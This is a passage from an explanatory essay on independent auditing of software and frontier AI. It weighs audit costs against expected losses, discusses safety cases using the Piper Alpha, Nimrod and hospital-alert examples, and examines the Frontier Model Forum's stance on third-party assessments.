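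Companies may have fixed some of these faults without saying so or without crediting the evaluator, so the true share of ignored findings is probably lower. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that British and American government testers found and developers fixed before release. But in the hospital example, the $10 million loss justifies the audit only if someone is at least 50% likely to act on the auditor's findings. There is little public evidence that AI companies are that likely to act.

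The rule also adds up everyone's losses, however unequally they fall. If the software company would bear only $1 million of the $10 million loss, it will compare a benefit of $12,000 with a cost of $59,800 and refuse the audit, even though the combined benefit to everyone exceeds the cost. The hospital could pay for the audit itself, or a law could require the audit or make the company bear more of the loss.

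Some harm can't be undone. A bank can compensate an applicant it wrongly refused, but no payment could give Seema Misra back the time she spent in prison because of Horizon. There is more reason to wait when a mistake would be permanent, because the designer can still release the system later. The rule is also little help with possible catastrophes, because both the probability and the loss would be guesses. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster would justify spending almost $60 million on a check with a 60% chance of finding the danger, but different guesses could justify spending almost any amount.

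Even for ordinary systems, *p* is hard to estimate. In the hospital example, the audit is worth its cost only if *p* is above about 1%, but nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance of a serious fault from a 2% chance in a new kind of software. The designer usually knows the most about *p*, but an outsider has little reason to accept the designer's estimate when the designer's judgement is in question. A brief first review could improve the hospital's own estimate. If an engineer finds three careless mistakes in two days, the hospital has good reason to raise that estimate and pay for the full audit.

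Finally, designers may take more care if they expect a check. Suppose a fault would cause a loss of $2 million. Auditing every system would cost $59,800 per system and prevent an average loss of only $24,000. But suppose a regulator audits one system in five at random, and designers who know this take enough care to halve *p* to 1%. The extra care prevents an average loss of $20,000 per system and the audits prevent another $2,400, while the audits cost just under $12,000 per system. The scheme is worthwhile if the extra care costs less than about $10,400 per system.

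Gujarat's plants polluted less under better audits, and Brundage and colleagues expect AI companies to invest in safeguards earlier if they know outsiders will review them. But designers might become careless if they rely on the auditor to catch their mistakes.

### The designer argues and someone else attacks

Designers and outside experts can each do the part of the work they are better placed to do. With a safety case, for example, the designer argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and someone else looks for flaws in the argument. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

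Suppose that a company wants to show that a hospital's staff will not miss more deteriorating patients with its alert software than they do now. Its safety case might rest on three claims:

1. The software catches at least 75% of deteriorating patients at this hospital. The evidence is a test on 2,000 past stays.
2. Nurses reach the patient within 15 minutes of an alert. The evidence is a four-week trial.
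3. Nurses find most of the patients whom the software misses, because they keep up their usual rounds. The evidence is the hospital's written policy.

A critic might ask whether the trial included nights and weekends. She would also notice that a policy doesn't show what nurses do. If they come to rely on the alerts and shorten their rounds, the third claim is false and the argument fails, even if the first two claims are true. The company would then have to observe nurses on the wards or make a more modest claim. The critic doesn't need to know the software as well as its designers do, because they have written down what must be true for it to be safe.

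Small doubts also add up. If each of the three claims is 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is only about 86%.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends a similar review for frontier AI. If a company claimed that a model can't meaningfully help someone develop a biological weapon, reviewers would trace the argument from test results to that conclusion. They would look for common mistakes, such as assuming a danger doesn't exist because nobody has found evidence of it, or underestimating what an attacker can do. The forum admits that people who only read documents may miss how safeguards fail under attack, because the documents describe how the safeguards are supposed to work. Outside testers therefore need to try to break the safeguards.

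Safety cases can also become the kind of paperwork Power describes. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a formality. BAE had left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without examining it properly. The value of a safety case depends on how hard a critic tries to find faults in it, so the critic needs enough time, access to the evidence and a reason to look for them.

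The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work. It says internal teams know their systems well, while outsiders bring specialist knowledge and different methods. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum, an industry body, in 2023, so its members are among the companies that outsiders would assess, and they have an interest in keeping control of the process. The forum's report describes developers as choosing when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them.

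The forum is still right in its main point that outsiders who visit for a few weeks can't replace engineers who watch a system every day, and Brundage and colleagues agree. But a company that chooses the timing and depth of every assessment can keep outsiders away from its weakest work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the approach behind California's SB 53 as also giving government bodies the power to verify what companies say about their safety practices.

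Designers are usually the best people to explain how a system works, list its known faults and repair it, but outside checkers should choose at least some of the tests, data and definitions themselves. Charnock and colleagues want AI companies to publish which of their evaluators' recommendations they will adopt and to report on their progress. They also want serious unresolved concerns to go to the board and eventually to a government body. Sometimes both sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether the remaining risk is worth taking. More testing won't settle that disagreement, and an auditor has no more right to decide it than the designer does.
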